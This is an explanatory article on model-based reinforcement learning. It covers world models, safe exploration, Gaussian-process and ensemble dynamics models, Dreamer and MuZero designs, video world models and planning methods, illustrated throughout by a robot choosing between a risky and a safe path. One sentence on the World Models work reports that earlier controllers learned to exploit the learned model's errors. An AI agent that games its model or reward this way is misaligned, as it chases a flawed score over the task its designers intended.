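# Model-based reinforcement learning: learning from less real experience, and training more safely

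## What a model of the environment is, and why real experience is costly

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns what to do by acting and collecting rewards. The agent may be a program that plays a video game, or the controller of a robot arm or a car. It tries actions, observes what follows, and gradually shifts towards those that bring more reward, without being shown the correct action. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns a model of its environment, which predicts what will follow an action before the agent takes it. The agent can use this model to compare actions in advance or practise on predicted experience, and so take fewer actions in the real environment.

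Researchers usually call the learned predictor a world model. It may be a small table of numbers or a neural network that generates video. Given the current situation and an action, it predicts the next situation and often the reward. An agent that trains on these predictions can learn from less real experience, and the mistakes it makes inside them hurt nobody. Both benefits depend on how closely the predictions match the environment, and predictions tend to be worst in situations where the agent has little experience, which are often the dangerous ones.

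### A robot with two paths

Suppose a robot has to cross a raised platform to reach a goal. The edge path takes 4 steps, and at each step the robot has a 5% chance of falling off. The inner path takes 8 steps and carries no risk. The robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal.

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, defines the environment as everything outside the agent. The environment is always in some state, which for this robot is the square it stands on. In general, a state must include everything about the past that affects what happens next. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and other texts call this requirement the Markov property. If one of the robot's wheels grew looser with every lap, the state would have to include more than the square.

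The robot picks an action, such as a step forward, and the environment returns a next state and a reward, a single number. The transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state for each state and action. A step forward along the edge leads to the next square with probability 0.95 and to the floor with probability 0.05. On the inner path, it always leads to the next square. Moerland and colleagues write these probabilities as a function T and the rewards as a function R in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). A world model in the strict sense is an estimate of T, and usually of R too.

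A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action from what it observes; it may involve chance. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, here 0.95. The value of a state under a policy is the return the agent can expect if it starts in that state and follows the policy.

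On the inner path, the reward comes on the eighth step and is discounted seven times, so the return is always 0.95⁷, or about 0.698. A robot that crosses by the edge gets a higher return, 0.95³ or about 0.857, but its probability of crossing is only 0.95⁴, or about 0.815. If a fall ends the run with a reward of 0, the value of the edge path is 0.95³ × 0.95⁴ = 0.95⁷, exactly the same as the inner path. A 5% chance of losing everything reduces the value as much as one step of discounting at 0.95, so each step along the edge reduces it as much as two steps on the inner path.

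| | Edge path | Inner path |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 4 | 8 |
| Chance of a fall per crossing | 18.5% | 0% |
| Return if the robot arrives | 0.857 | 0.698 |
| Value if a fall pays 0 | 0.698 | 0.698 |
| Value if a fall pays −1 | 0.526 | 0.698 |

An agent that maximises its return is therefore indifferent between a route on which it never falls and one on which it falls almost once in five crossings. The original reward includes no penalty for a fall, which only stops the robot from collecting its 1. The designers can add a penalty for falling, as in the last row of the table, or they can prohibit falls and count each one as a safety violation, regardless of its effect on the return.

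### Learning from falls and predicting them

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) divides the methods for finding a good policy into two families. Model-based methods learn the transition probabilities and rewards and use them to solve the problem. Model-free methods look for a good policy directly, without learning how the environment works. (A model-free agent often predicts something too, but what it predicts is its own future return.)

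A model-free robot might keep a running estimate of each path's return and adjust it after every crossing. It learns about the danger of the edge by falling off. Learning is slow because the return varies so much between crossings, with most returning 0.857 and the rest zero. After 100 crossings by the edge, the estimate would still typically be off by about 0.03, and the robot would have fallen about 19 times.

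A model-based robot uses its crossings to estimate what a single step does. Once it has estimated the 5% risk, it can calculate the rest. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that a known model turns the learning problem into a planning problem, which the agent can solve by working backwards. The value of a state is the expected reward of the next step plus γ times the value of the state where that step leads. The last square on the edge is worth 0.95, because the robot reaches the goal from there 95% of the time. The square before it is worth 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.857, with one factor for each of the two risks and one for the delay. Repeating this calculation twice gives 0.774 and then 0.698 at the start.

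The robot can also use the model to predict outcomes it has never experienced. If the designers change the penalty for a fall to 1, the model-based robot can recompute both values without taking a step, while the robot with two running averages has to re-estimate the edge's value from more crossings. If a new route has six steps along the same kind of edge, the model-based robot can calculate a 26% chance of a fall before trying it. These calculations all depend on the 5% figure, which the robot must first obtain.

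### Time, wear and harm

A real step is one action taken in the actual environment, while an imagined step is one that the world model predicts. Real steps take longer. A computer can run many imagined steps at once and at any speed, but a physical robot can move only as fast as its motors allow, and someone has to put it back at the start after each attempt. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) estimates that a standard agent such as DQN, an early deep-learning method that estimates the value of each action, makes on the order of a million catastrophic mistakes during training, such as jumping off a cliff. If lifting a fallen robot back onto its platform took one minute, doing so a million times would take almost two years.

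Ordinary steps also wear out the robot's batteries and gears, and an untrained controller can destroy the robot. Wear changes the transition probabilities too, so if a joint has loosened since last month, what the agent learned from that month's data may no longer hold.

A larger budget can provide more robots and more hours of training, which partly solves the problems of time and wear. It does less to prevent harm. A car in training can hit a pedestrian, and a trading program can lose its owner's savings while it learns which trades are bad. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) observe in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* that an agent that collects its own data has to act on a partly trained policy, so the risk is present from the start of training.

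### The safe exploration problem

García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the field to cover performance and safety constraints during learning as well as after deployment. Learning is the difficult part because an agent has to explore, sometimes taking actions that do not look best in order to learn about them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) points out that the agent does not understand the consequences of these actions well, and that common exploration rules make no attempt to avoid danger. Epsilon-greedy, for example, picks an action at random some fraction of the time, and a random action can take the robot off the platform. R-max treats whatever the agent has not yet tried as promising, which would draw the robot towards an unfamiliar edge.

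This leads to the safe exploration problem, in which an agent that learns only from its own experience must make a mistake to learn to avoid it. Saunders and colleagues, in *Trial without Error* (2017), conclude that ordinary agents cannot learn a task with zero catastrophes, because they avoid catastrophic actions only after trying them. Even one catastrophe may not be enough to teach an agent to avoid the next. They trained a model-free agent on the video game Pong and tracked the probability that its policy gave to a catastrophic action. After the agent had mastered the game, that probability kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten. They attribute the relapses to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network training on new experience overwrites what it learned from old experience. In a related test, the rate of attempted catastrophes dropped only when they switched the learning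 off.

To do better, an agent needs information from outside its own trials. Designers can often supply it as a rule. Amodei and colleagues note that hard-coding the agent to avoid catastrophic behaviour is often enough in real projects, and for the two-path robot a ban on edge squares would work. This approach works as long as someone can list the dangers beforehand. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) instead proposes giving the agent a separate safety policy, fixed before exploration begins, that takes over when the main policy is about to make a mistake. The method also assumes that an unvisited state is probably safe if it lies near a known safe state and far enough from the states that end a run.

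A world model does not remove this problem by itself. If the robot has only walked the inner path, its data contain no falls, and a model fitted to those data may well predict that the edge is as firm as the middle. Once a fall has been recorded, the robot can learn more from it by reusing it in any number of imagined crossings. The model can also learn from falls outside the robot's own experience, such as those of another robot or a person recorded on camera.

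### Recordings and simulators

Who bears the risk of training, and when, depends on where the data come from. In online training, the agent keeps acting in the environment, and each new version of its policy collects fresh data. In offline training, the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings. It takes no new real steps, so the training adds no danger of its own, though making the recordings may have been dangerous. But the agent also can't test its guesses by trying actions.

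Online training does not guarantee that the agent will use that chance. Schmidhuber's 1990 conference paper, *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments*, compared two training schedules. In the first, the model is trained on random interactions and then frozen while the controller learns. Schmidhuber expected this to fail as soon as the environment changed significantly. In the second, the model and the controller learn together, but they risk what he called deadlock, in which the controller keeps repeating one action and the model never learns what the alternatives would have done. For example, if a robot took the inner path early and got a good result, it could keep taking that path, and its model's predictions about the edge could stay wrong.

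A simulator is a program that stands in for the environment. Programmers can write one by hand from the laws of physics or the rules of a game. Schmidhuber noted that using equations as the model saves the time needed to train one, but somebody has to know the equations. His students had the equations for a cart with a pole balanced on top. A controller at first dropped the pole after about 25 steps on average, but within a few hundred trials it could sometimes keep the pole up for more than 1,000. A learned simulator is a world model used the same way, with its behaviour fitted to recordings. It can cover things for which nobody has equations, such as how pedestrians react to an approaching car, but it can be wrong about anything the recordings leave out.

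In much of the research, the "real" environment is a hand-written simulator, such as a video game or a physics engine. A real step then means a step in that program rather than one predicted by the learned model. These experiments can measure how many real steps a model saves, but they are a poor guide to how much harm the agent's mistakes during training would do outside the simulator, because mistakes inside it do no harm.

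### Origins

The idea took its present shape around 1990. Richard Sutton's *Integrated Architectures for Learning, Planning, and Reacting Based on Approximating Dynamic Programming* (1990) presented Dyna, a design in which the agent learns a world model while it acts and trains on imagined steps between real ones. In his *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, an agent in a maze of 6 by 9 squares took 100 imagined steps for every real one and generally followed the shortest path by its fourth trip. The maze was small enough to store in a table, a limitation Sutton acknowledged. Schmidhuber instead used recurrent neural networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next. One network learned to predict the agent's inputs, including signals for pain and pleasure, and a second used those predictions to learn how to act. Schmidhuber's retrospective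 *Deep Learning* (2020) dates planning with recurrent world models to this work. The broader idea has no single inventor. *Planning with an Adaptive World Model*, by Thrun, Möller and Linden (1990), used the term "world model" at the same conference as Sutton's second paper. Sutton also cited earlier learners with world models, dating back to 1981.

The term returned to prominence with *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which aimed to distil a series of papers from 1990 to 2015. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls it the first work to make this kind of training succeed at scale from raw pixels, and credits newer tools rather than a new design. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 runs of an agent acting at random in a shooting game about dodging fireballs, fitted a world model to the recordings, and trained a small controller entirely inside that model. In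 the actual game, the controller survived for about 1,100 steps on average, above the 750 that counted as solving the task, although earlier controllers had learned to exploit the model's errors. Collecting the recordings would have been expensive outside a game. An agent acting at random lasted about 210 of a possible 2,100 steps, so nearly all of the 10,000 runs must have ended in its death.

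## How a model is learned from recorded experience

The simplest way to learn a world model is to count outcomes. If the robot has taken 100 steps along the edge and fallen on 5 of them, it estimates the chance of a fall at 5%. A table of such transition probabilities for every state and action is a complete model of a small environment.

Counting is a special case of maximum likelihood, which means choosing the model that makes the recorded data most probable. Suppose the model gives each edge step a fall probability p, and n recorded steps include k falls. The loss, a number that training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of the probability of the data:

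loss(p) = −k log p − (n − k) log(1 − p)

This loss is smallest at p = k/n, the same estimate we get by counting. Many of the neural networks below are trained to minimise a loss of this kind by adjusting millions of internal numbers instead of a single p.

An estimate from 100 steps is typically off by about 2 percentage points. This error is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and shrinks as the robot takes more steps. The 5% chance of falling is aleatoric uncertainty, or randomness in the environment, so even a perfect model could not predict on which step the robot will fall. With little data, luck can make a risky step look safe. A robot that takes 20 edge steps has a 36% chance of not falling at all, and the estimated risk in its table would then be zero.

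A table also treats every state separately, so it contains no prediction for a square that the robot has never visited. Positions and speeds vary continuously, and even a small colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 numbers, so a robot with a camera would almost never see the same image twice. Larger problems need a model that generalises from recorded steps to similar ones.

### Gaussian processes and ensembles

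PILCO, a method that Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen (2015), in *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*, describe in detail, generalises by similarity. Its input is a list of numbers for the current state and action, such as angles, speeds and motor force. Its output is the change in the state over one time step. The model is a Gaussian process, which predicts the outcome at a new point by combining recorded outcomes, with the most similar points counting most. The similarity of two inputs x and x′ falls with the distance between them:

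k(x, x′) = σ_f² exp(−½ Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² / ℓᵢ²)

The length-scale ℓᵢ determines how far apart two inputs can be in dimension i while the output at one still helps predict the output at the other. Training fits the length-scales, the overall variance σ_f² and a noise level by maximizing the probability of the recorded data.

Each prediction is a bell curve with a mean and a variance. Far from any data, the mean returns to "no change" and the variance grows. *PIPPS* (2019), which uses the same kind of model, separates this variance into a part due to a lack of nearby data and a part due to noise. Deisenroth and colleagues tested the effect of the variance on a task where a cart must swing a pole upright and balance it. Learning succeeded 94.52% of the time with the full model, but never when they kept the mean and discarded the model's uncertainty. Random early actions rarely bring the pole near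 the top, so the model has to extrapolate there, and without the variance the planner uses arbitrary predictions as if they were certain.

A bell curve describes the edge path poorly because it has only one peak. If the platform is 1 metre high, the robot's height after a step is either 1 metre or zero. The best-fitting bell curve centres on 95 centimetres, a height the robot never has after a step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) adds that common Gaussian processes assume smooth changes, while a robot's motion changes abruptly when it touches something. Gaussian processes also need a very large amount of computation as data accumulate.

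Their own method, PETS, uses neural networks instead. Each network takes a state and an action and outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for the next state s′. For a state with a single number, the loss is the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, leaving out constants:

loss = Σ [(μ − s′)² / σ² + log σ²]

The first term divides the squared error by the predicted variance, so an error raises the loss more when the predicted variance is small. The second term penalizes predicting a large variance everywhere. For an error of 1, a predicted variance of 1 gives a loss of 1, a variance of 0.01 gives about 95, and a variance of 100 gives about 4.6. Training therefore pushes the predicted variance towards the typical squared error.

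The variance from one network covers only aleatoric uncertainty, and Chua and colleagues warn that it can take any value for inputs unlike the training data. To capture epistemic uncertainty, they train an ensemble of five networks. Each network has its own dataset, drawn at random with replacement from the recorded steps, so it misses about 37% of the steps. The networks make similar predictions where data are plentiful but extrapolate differently elsewhere. The variance between their mean predictions measures epistemic uncertainty, and the average of their own variances measures aleatoric uncertainty.

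Suppose the five members of an ensemble estimate the risk of a fall on a familiar edge square at 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6%, and on a new square at 0, 0, 1, 4 and 20%. Both sets average 5%, but the robot should rely only on the first estimate. In Chua and colleagues' experiments on four simulated control tasks, ensembles of networks that predict variances performed best on all but the simplest task, and a single network that doesn't predict a variance performed worst.

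An action can still be dangerous when the models' predictions agree. If the robot has taken 20 edge steps without a fall, every resampled dataset also contains no falls, so all five tables would put the risk at zero. Predictions from neural networks that start from different random weights may differ more, but they won't necessarily differ about the risk of a fall. PETS also still represents each network's prediction as a bell curve, and it needs the state as a short list of numbers.

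### Recurrent latent models

A robot with a camera has no such list. A single image does not show how fast the robot is moving or what is behind it. Recurrent latent models therefore compute a latent state, a compressed numerical description of the situation, from the sequence of images and actions so far. PlaNet, the agent in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (2018), gave this state a deterministic part, which can carry memory, and a random part, which allows for several possible futures. DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, introduced, uses the same structure:

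- Memory: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)
- Prediction before the image: ẑₜ ~ p(z | hₜ)
- Encoding after the image: zₜ ~ q(z | hₜ, xₜ)

The network first updates its memory h from the previous latent z and the previous action a. It predicts the next latent, ẑ, from the memory alone. An encoder then computes the latent z from both the memory and the new image x. Other networks use h and z to reconstruct the image and predict the reward and whether the run continues. Imagined steps have no image, so the model uses its own prediction ẑ in place of z. It doesn't have to generate images during these steps either. *Models, Pixels, and Rewards* (2020) names this as PlaNet's main advantage because it makes imagined steps fast.

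DreamerV3's loss has three terms:

loss = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 × L_rep

L_pred is the negative log-likelihood of the actual image, reward and continuation. The other two terms use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q log(q / p)

The KL divergence is zero when the prediction and the encoding are identical. If the model gave a fall a probability of 5%, the divergence is about 0.05 when the image then shows the robot still standing, and about 3 when it shows the robot on the floor. L_dyn moves the prediction towards the encoding. L_rep moves the encoding towards the prediction, which encourages the encoder to keep what is predictable. An encoder could make both terms zero by ignoring the images and always producing the same latent. The reconstruction term discourages this, and Hafner and colleagues also switch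 off each KL term whenever it falls below 1, a technique called free bits.

DreamerV3's latents are sets of discrete variables, each with its own probabilities. They can represent "still on the platform" and "on the floor" as separate outcomes, which a single bell curve can't do.

The weakness of this family is that the reconstruction loss depends on how much of the image something occupies, regardless of its importance. A small crack in the platform contributes less to the loss than a large moving shadow. Earlier models needed different settings for different kinds of image, because much of a detailed 3D scene is irrelevant to control, while a single pixel can matter in a simple game. DreamerV3 handles both with one configuration, but its loss still doesn't directly train the encoder to prioritize the crack over the shadow.

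### Models that predict only what decisions need

MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, has no decoder. It consists of three functions, described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019). The first turns recent observations into a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and an action and returns a reward and the next hidden state. The third takes a hidden state and returns a policy and a value.

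To train it, they take a stretch of recorded play and run the model forward for five steps with the actions that the agent really took. At each step k they compare three predictions with their targets:

loss = Σₖ [reward error + value error + policy error] + c‖θ‖²

The reward target is the reward the agent received. The value target is the final result in board games, and in Atari games it is the sum of the next few discounted rewards plus an estimate of later rewards. The policy target comes from MuZero's search through possible moves, which usually finds better moves than the policy network alone. The last term keeps the network's weights θ small. No term compares the hidden state with an image or the true state of the game, so the hidden state can take any form that gives the right predictions.

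*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, 2020) provides a theory for such models. A Bellman update is one step of the backward calculation that gave each edge square its value. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if they produce the same Bellman updates. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) explains that value equivalence lets a model ignore aspects of the environment that are irrelevant to the task.

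The two-path robot shows what such a model might leave out. On the last edge square, one model predicts that the robot reaches the goal with probability 0.95 and receives a reward of 1. Another predicts that it always reaches the goal and receives 0.95. The models are value equivalent there because both give the square a value of 0.95, but the second predicts no falls. If the designers then introduce a penalty of 1 for falling, the first model immediately gives the new value of 0.90, while the second still gives 0.95. MuZero's design is closer to the second model, because it returns a single next hidden state for each action and cannot branch into separate states for a robot that is standing and one that has fallen. Schrittwieser and colleagues left random transitions to future work.

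MuZero's model also depends on the policy that collected its data. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained dozens of MuZero agents on three deterministic games and compared the returns the learned models predicted with the actual returns. The errors grew as the evaluated policy became less like the one that had collected the data, and the models were generally too inaccurate to evaluate unfamiliar policies.

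*TD-MPC2* (2023) presents an intermediate design for robot control. It predicts rewards and values, and it also trains the predicted next latent to match the encoder's output for the observation that really followed:

consistency loss = ‖d(zₜ, aₜ) − h(oₜ₊₁)‖²

Here h is the encoder and d the latent dynamics. An encoder that mapped every observation to the same point would make this loss zero, but the other losses discourage this because the same point could not predict different rewards and values. *Time-Aware World Model for Adaptive Prediction and Control* (2025) explains that the decoder is left out because reconstructing observations takes a lot of computation and many of their elements are irrelevant to control.

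Squared error has a drawback when an action can have two outcomes, because the single latent that minimises the error lies between them. *Discrete Codebook World Models for Continuous Control* (2025) replaced TD-MPC2's latents with discrete, random ones and found some improvement on ten simulated control tasks and about equal performance on ten robot-arm tasks. TD-MPC2's latents can still retain a good deal of physics. *Recovered or Memorized?* (2026) translated them back into the observations of a simulated pendulum and found that they followed the simulator under some conditions, most consistently at a horizon of 10 steps. This is an easy case, though, because a pendulum has very little irrelevant detail to discard.

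### Video models

Other researchers have moved towards predicting everything in view. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) argues that earlier Dreamer models lack the capacity for complex real-world data. The paper introduces Dreamer 4, whose architecture comes from video generators. One network, the tokenizer, compresses each frame into a few hundred short lists of numbers, called tokens, and can turn them back into an image. A second network predicts the tokens of the next frame from the earlier frames and the actions. Both are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to combine information from different parts of a frame and from earlier frames. A later training phase adds a reward predictor.

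A network that minimised the squared error of the next frame would produce an average of the possible futures. After a step along the edge, it would show a solid robot on the platform and a faint one on the floor. Denoising avoids this. During training, the network receives a mixture of a real frame x₁ and random noise x₀:

x_τ = (1 − τ)x₀ + τx₁

The signal level τ runs from 0, pure noise, to 1, a clean frame. In the standard version, called flow matching, the network learns to predict x₁ − x₀, the direction from the noise x₀ to the frame x₁. To generate a new frame, it starts with pure noise and repeatedly moves a small step in the predicted direction. Different starting noise leads to different frames, each showing one definite outcome. If training has gone well, about 5% of the frames after an edge step show a fall.

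Each small step takes one pass through the network, and typical diffusion models need 64 or more steps per frame. Dreamer 4 needs four because it is trained with a method that Hafner and colleagues call shortcut forcing. The "shortcut" part gives the network the desired step size as an extra input. For the smallest step size, the network learns from real frames as before. For each larger size, it learns to match the combined result of two of its own steps half as long. For example, it learns to make one quarter-length step end where two eighth-length steps would. The "forcing" part gives every frame in a training clip its own noise level, so the network learns to continue from a history that is clean or slightly noisy.

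Dreamer 4 also predicts the clean frame x₁ (in compressed form) instead of the direction x₁ − x₀. The direction includes the noise, so a network that predicts it has to output a lot of fine random detail. Small errors in that detail hardly matter when the network generates a whole clip at once, but an agent's world model produces one frame at a time and uses each frame as input for the next, so the errors can build up. At the smallest step size, the loss is the squared distance between the predicted and the real clean frame. The loss also gives less weight to very noisy inputs, from which the network can predict little more than an average frame.

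Hafner and colleagues introduced the changes one at a time and measured the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), which compares the statistics of generated and real videos. A lower FVD is better because it means the two sets of statistics are closer.

| Changes, each added to the last | Frames per second | FVD |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline with 64 passes per frame | 0.8 | 306 |
| 4 passes per frame | 9.1 | 875 |
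| Shortcut training | 9.1 | 329 |
| Network outputs clean frames | 9.1 | 326 |
| Loss compares clean frames | 9.1 | 151 |
| Less weight on noisy inputs | 9.1 | 102 |
| Final model, after changes to the architecture | 21.4 | 57 |

Shortcut training recovered almost all the quality lost by cutting the number of passes to 4. Training the network to output clean frames made almost no difference by itself, but also computing the loss on clean frames more than halved the distance.

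Dreamer 4's final model runs slightly faster than Minecraft, the video game it was trained on, and an agent trained inside the model collected diamonds in the game. But the model can draw on only the last 9.6 seconds of video. Anything out of view for longer, such as a hole the player dug a minute ago, may have changed when the player looks back. The model also generates samples without calculating how likely they are, so estimating the risk of a fall means generating many futures and counting the falls.

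### Predicting pixels or only what matters

Schrittwieser and colleagues argue against predicting pixels because planning with full images takes too much computation in large problems, and even a compressed model uses most of its capacity on potentially irrelevant detail if it has to reconstruct them. Grimm argues more generally that an agent with limited capacity should use it for whatever improves its plans. As of 2019, no model that reconstructed images had matched the best model-free agents on Atari games, which supported their argument. That evidence is weaker now, because DreamerV3 reconstructs images and outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks, including Atari games.

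The first argument for predicting pixels is that an image gives the model more to learn from than a reward does. A robot on the inner path receives seven rewards of zero before its reward of 1, but every 64-by-64 image gives the model 12,288 numbers to predict. *TD-MPC2* acknowledges this attraction, although its own design has no decoder. As Chua and colleagues point out, a model that predicts what happens, rather than what it is worth, can also serve new tasks in the same environment. Such a model can learn from videos without rewards, and people can watch its predictions and notice errors.

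The choice depends largely on whether the designers know in advance what will matter. They do in chess, so a model of values is enough. But a robot's designers may later add a penalty or prohibit something new, and a value-equivalent model may have discarded the event they now care about. A model that predicts pixels is less likely to have discarded it, but still can, as the crack in the platform shows.

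Some recent systems combine the two approaches. In *World-Value-Action Model*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first train a video generator for robots by flow matching. They then freeze the generator and train a second network to predict the return of the generated future. Finally, they train both together with a network that produces the robot's actions.

### How few action labels a video model needs

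Most video comes without a record of the actions behind it. For example, a clip of a game shows the screen but not the keys the player pressed. To find out how many hours of video need recorded actions, Hafner and colleagues trained versions of Dreamer 4 on all 2,541 hours of a Minecraft dataset, but varied how many of those hours included the players' mouse and keyboard actions: 0, 10, 100, 1,000 or all of them. They then gave each version 320 frames of a video it hadn't been trained on, had it generate the next 16 frames from the player's actions, and compared those frames with the real ones.

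They used two measures of similarity. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compares images pixel by pixel:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(MAX² / MSE)

MAX is the largest possible pixel value and MSE is the mean squared error. Halving the MSE adds about 3 decibels. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches of the two images, and equals 1 when the images are identical. Hafner and colleagues rescaled both measures so that the version without actions scores 0% and the version with all of them scores 100%.

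| Hours with actions | PSNR gain | SSIM gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 53% | 75% |
| 100 | 85% | 100% |
| 2,541 | 100% | 100% |

The model kept most or all of the benefit with labels for about 4% of the video. Unlabelled video probably teaches the model what can happen next, such as the view turning left or right, so the labels only have to teach it which key leads to which outcome. However, the test covers less than a second of play and both measures average over the image, so the results are weak evidence about long sequences or small objects.

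In a second experiment, the labels came only from the Overworld, Minecraft's ordinary landscape. The model saw the game's two other worlds, the Nether and the End, only in unlabelled video, but in tests there it still reached 76% of the PSNR gain and 80% of the SSIM gain. The unlabelled video was essential, because a model that had never seen the Nether generated it poorly.

For the two-path robot, this suggests that a model could learn what happens at the edge from recordings of other robots' falls, and learn what this robot's commands do from a few hours of labelled driving on the inner path. Hafner and colleagues did not test learning from other robots' recordings. All their videos came from players with the same controls and the same body, whereas other robots may respond differently to the same command.

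## How an agent uses the model to choose actions

An agent can use a world model in two ways. It can plan, using the model to compare possible actions each time it has to make a choice, which takes computation at every decision. It can also practise by training a policy on imagined steps in advance. This takes computation during training, but the agent can then follow the policy without running the model.

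Neither use of the model determines which path the two-path robot should take, because even a correct model gives both paths the same value, about 0.698. This tie depends on the discount factor, γ. With γ = 0.997, which Hafner and colleagues use in DreamerV3, the inner path is worth 0.979 and the edge path 0.807. With γ = 0.9, the inner path is worth 0.478 and the edge path 0.594, so the robot should take the edge path. Designers choose γ to express how much delay matters, but their choice also determines how often the robot falls.

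### Model predictive control

Model predictive control is a planning loop that many robots use. At each decision, the agent:

1. takes its latest observation as the starting point;
2. samples many possible sequences of H actions, where H is the horizon;
3. runs each sequence through the world model;
4. scores each predicted future;
5. carries out the first action of the best sequence;
6. observes the result and starts again.

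A plan's score is usually the discounted sum of its H predicted rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_H. The agent discards most of each plan, but replanning at every step lets it correct for errors. If a wheel slips, the next plan starts from the robot's actual position. PETS, the ensemble method of Chua and colleagues, controls simulated robots this way.

Some planners save time by carrying out several actions before replanning. The robot controller in *Expert-Play Contouring Control* (2026) plans 25 actions ahead. It carries out 15 of them when pushing a T-shaped block on an ordinary surface, but only 5 on a slippery one, where predictions go wrong sooner. The robot in *Visuo-Tactile World Models* (2026), which plans from camera images and touch, carries out its whole plan before planning again.

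A short horizon can make a dangerous action look best even when the model is correct. Suppose the two-path robot looks 5 steps ahead. The edge path reaches the goal within that horizon and scores 0.698, while the inner path scores 0 because its reward comes on the eighth step. The robot therefore takes the edge path every time. Even with a penalty of 1 for falling, the edge path scores 0.526, so the robot still chooses it. The usual remedy is to add a learned value for the last predicted state. After 5 steps on the inner path, the robot has 3 left, so that state is worth 0.95². Discounting it by 0.95⁵ gives the inner path a score of 0.698, which equals the edge path's score without the penalty and exceeds its score with the penalty.

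Chance also affects which path the robot picks. If the planner estimates the edge's value from 20 imagined crossings, it rates the edge above the inner path only if at least 17 succeed. With a true success rate of 81.5%, that happens 48% of the time, so the robot is about equally likely to pick either path.

### Improving the samples

Purely random sequences are mostly bad ones. The cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein published in 1997, improves them over several rounds. *Bilinear World Models* (2026) describes a typical version, in which the planner draws N action sequences from a bell curve with mean μ and covariance Σ. The model predicts the latent state z_H at the end of each sequence **a**, and the planner computes a cost:

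cost(**a**) = ½ ‖z_H(**a**) − z*‖²

Here z* is the latent state of the goal. The planner keeps the K sequences with the lowest cost, called the elites, and sets μ and Σ to their mean and variance. It then draws new sequences from the updated distribution.

For example, suppose a robot has to choose how hard to push a block, and the best push is 1.4. It first samples five pushes from a distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and gets −0.9, −0.2, 0.3, 1.1 and 1.5. The two best are 1.1 and 1.5, so the next distribution has a mean of 1.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Almost all the new samples will be close to the best push.

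The method needs only the model's predictions, not its derivatives, so it works with any model. Its weakness is that the bell curve has only one peak. If half the elites turn left onto the edge path and half turn right onto the inner path, their mean goes straight ahead. Later rounds usually settle on one side, but which side can depend on chance.

The cost function can also fail to reflect risk. In the pseudocode of *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025), the model predicts a single next latent state for each action, as MuZero's does, and the planner scores only the last predicted state. A 5% chance of a fall would shift that prediction slightly at most, so the planner would score the path along the edge as if it were a shorter version of the inner path.

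Planning can take thousands of rollouts. In one set of tests, *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) used 300 candidates, 10 elites and 15 rounds, or 4,500 rollouts for a single action. In another, it assumed that the best route was a straight line, so the planner had to choose only one movement and needed just 120 candidates in a single round. *Expert-Play Contouring Control* uses 300 to 1,000 candidates and 30 rounds, or up to 30,000 rollouts per plan, although it starts each search from the previous plan.

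Longer horizons make the search harder. Li and colleagues prove that the share of feasible sequences shrinks exponentially with the horizon if the planner samples uniformly. If half of all random actions were feasible at each step, about 1 in 250 sequences of 8 actions would be feasible throughout, but only 1 in 34 million sequences of 25 actions. The cross-entropy method doesn't sample uniformly after its first round, so the proof overstates how hard the search is for that method. Planners still need a reasonable starting point. *DexLatentWorld* (2026), a system for robot hands and grippers, fits its first bell curve to movements inferred from recorded data. To reduce the number of choices, the planners that *world2vec* (2026) tuned for its baseline models hold each action for 2 to 5 model steps, so 4 to 12 choices cover half a second to a second.

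### Tree search

In a board game, a player chooses among separate moves, which can't be averaged, so MuZero, developed by Schrittwieser and colleagues, searches a tree. The root is the current position, each branch is an action, and each node is a hidden state the learned model predicts. MuZero builds the tree through repeated simulations, each with three stages.

In the selection stage, the simulation starts at the root and follows the action with the highest score at each node:

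score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average value found so far after action a, on a scale from 0 to 1. P(a) is the probability the policy network gives that action. N(a) is the number of earlier simulations that took action a, and N is the total for all actions at that node. The factor c starts at 1.25 and grows very slowly with N. The second part of the score favours actions with a high P(a) and few visits.

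Suppose two actions each have a probability of 0.5. The first has 8 visits and an average value of 0.7, and the second has 2 visits and an average of 0.6. Their scores are 0.92 and 1.26, so the next simulation tries the second action despite its lower average.

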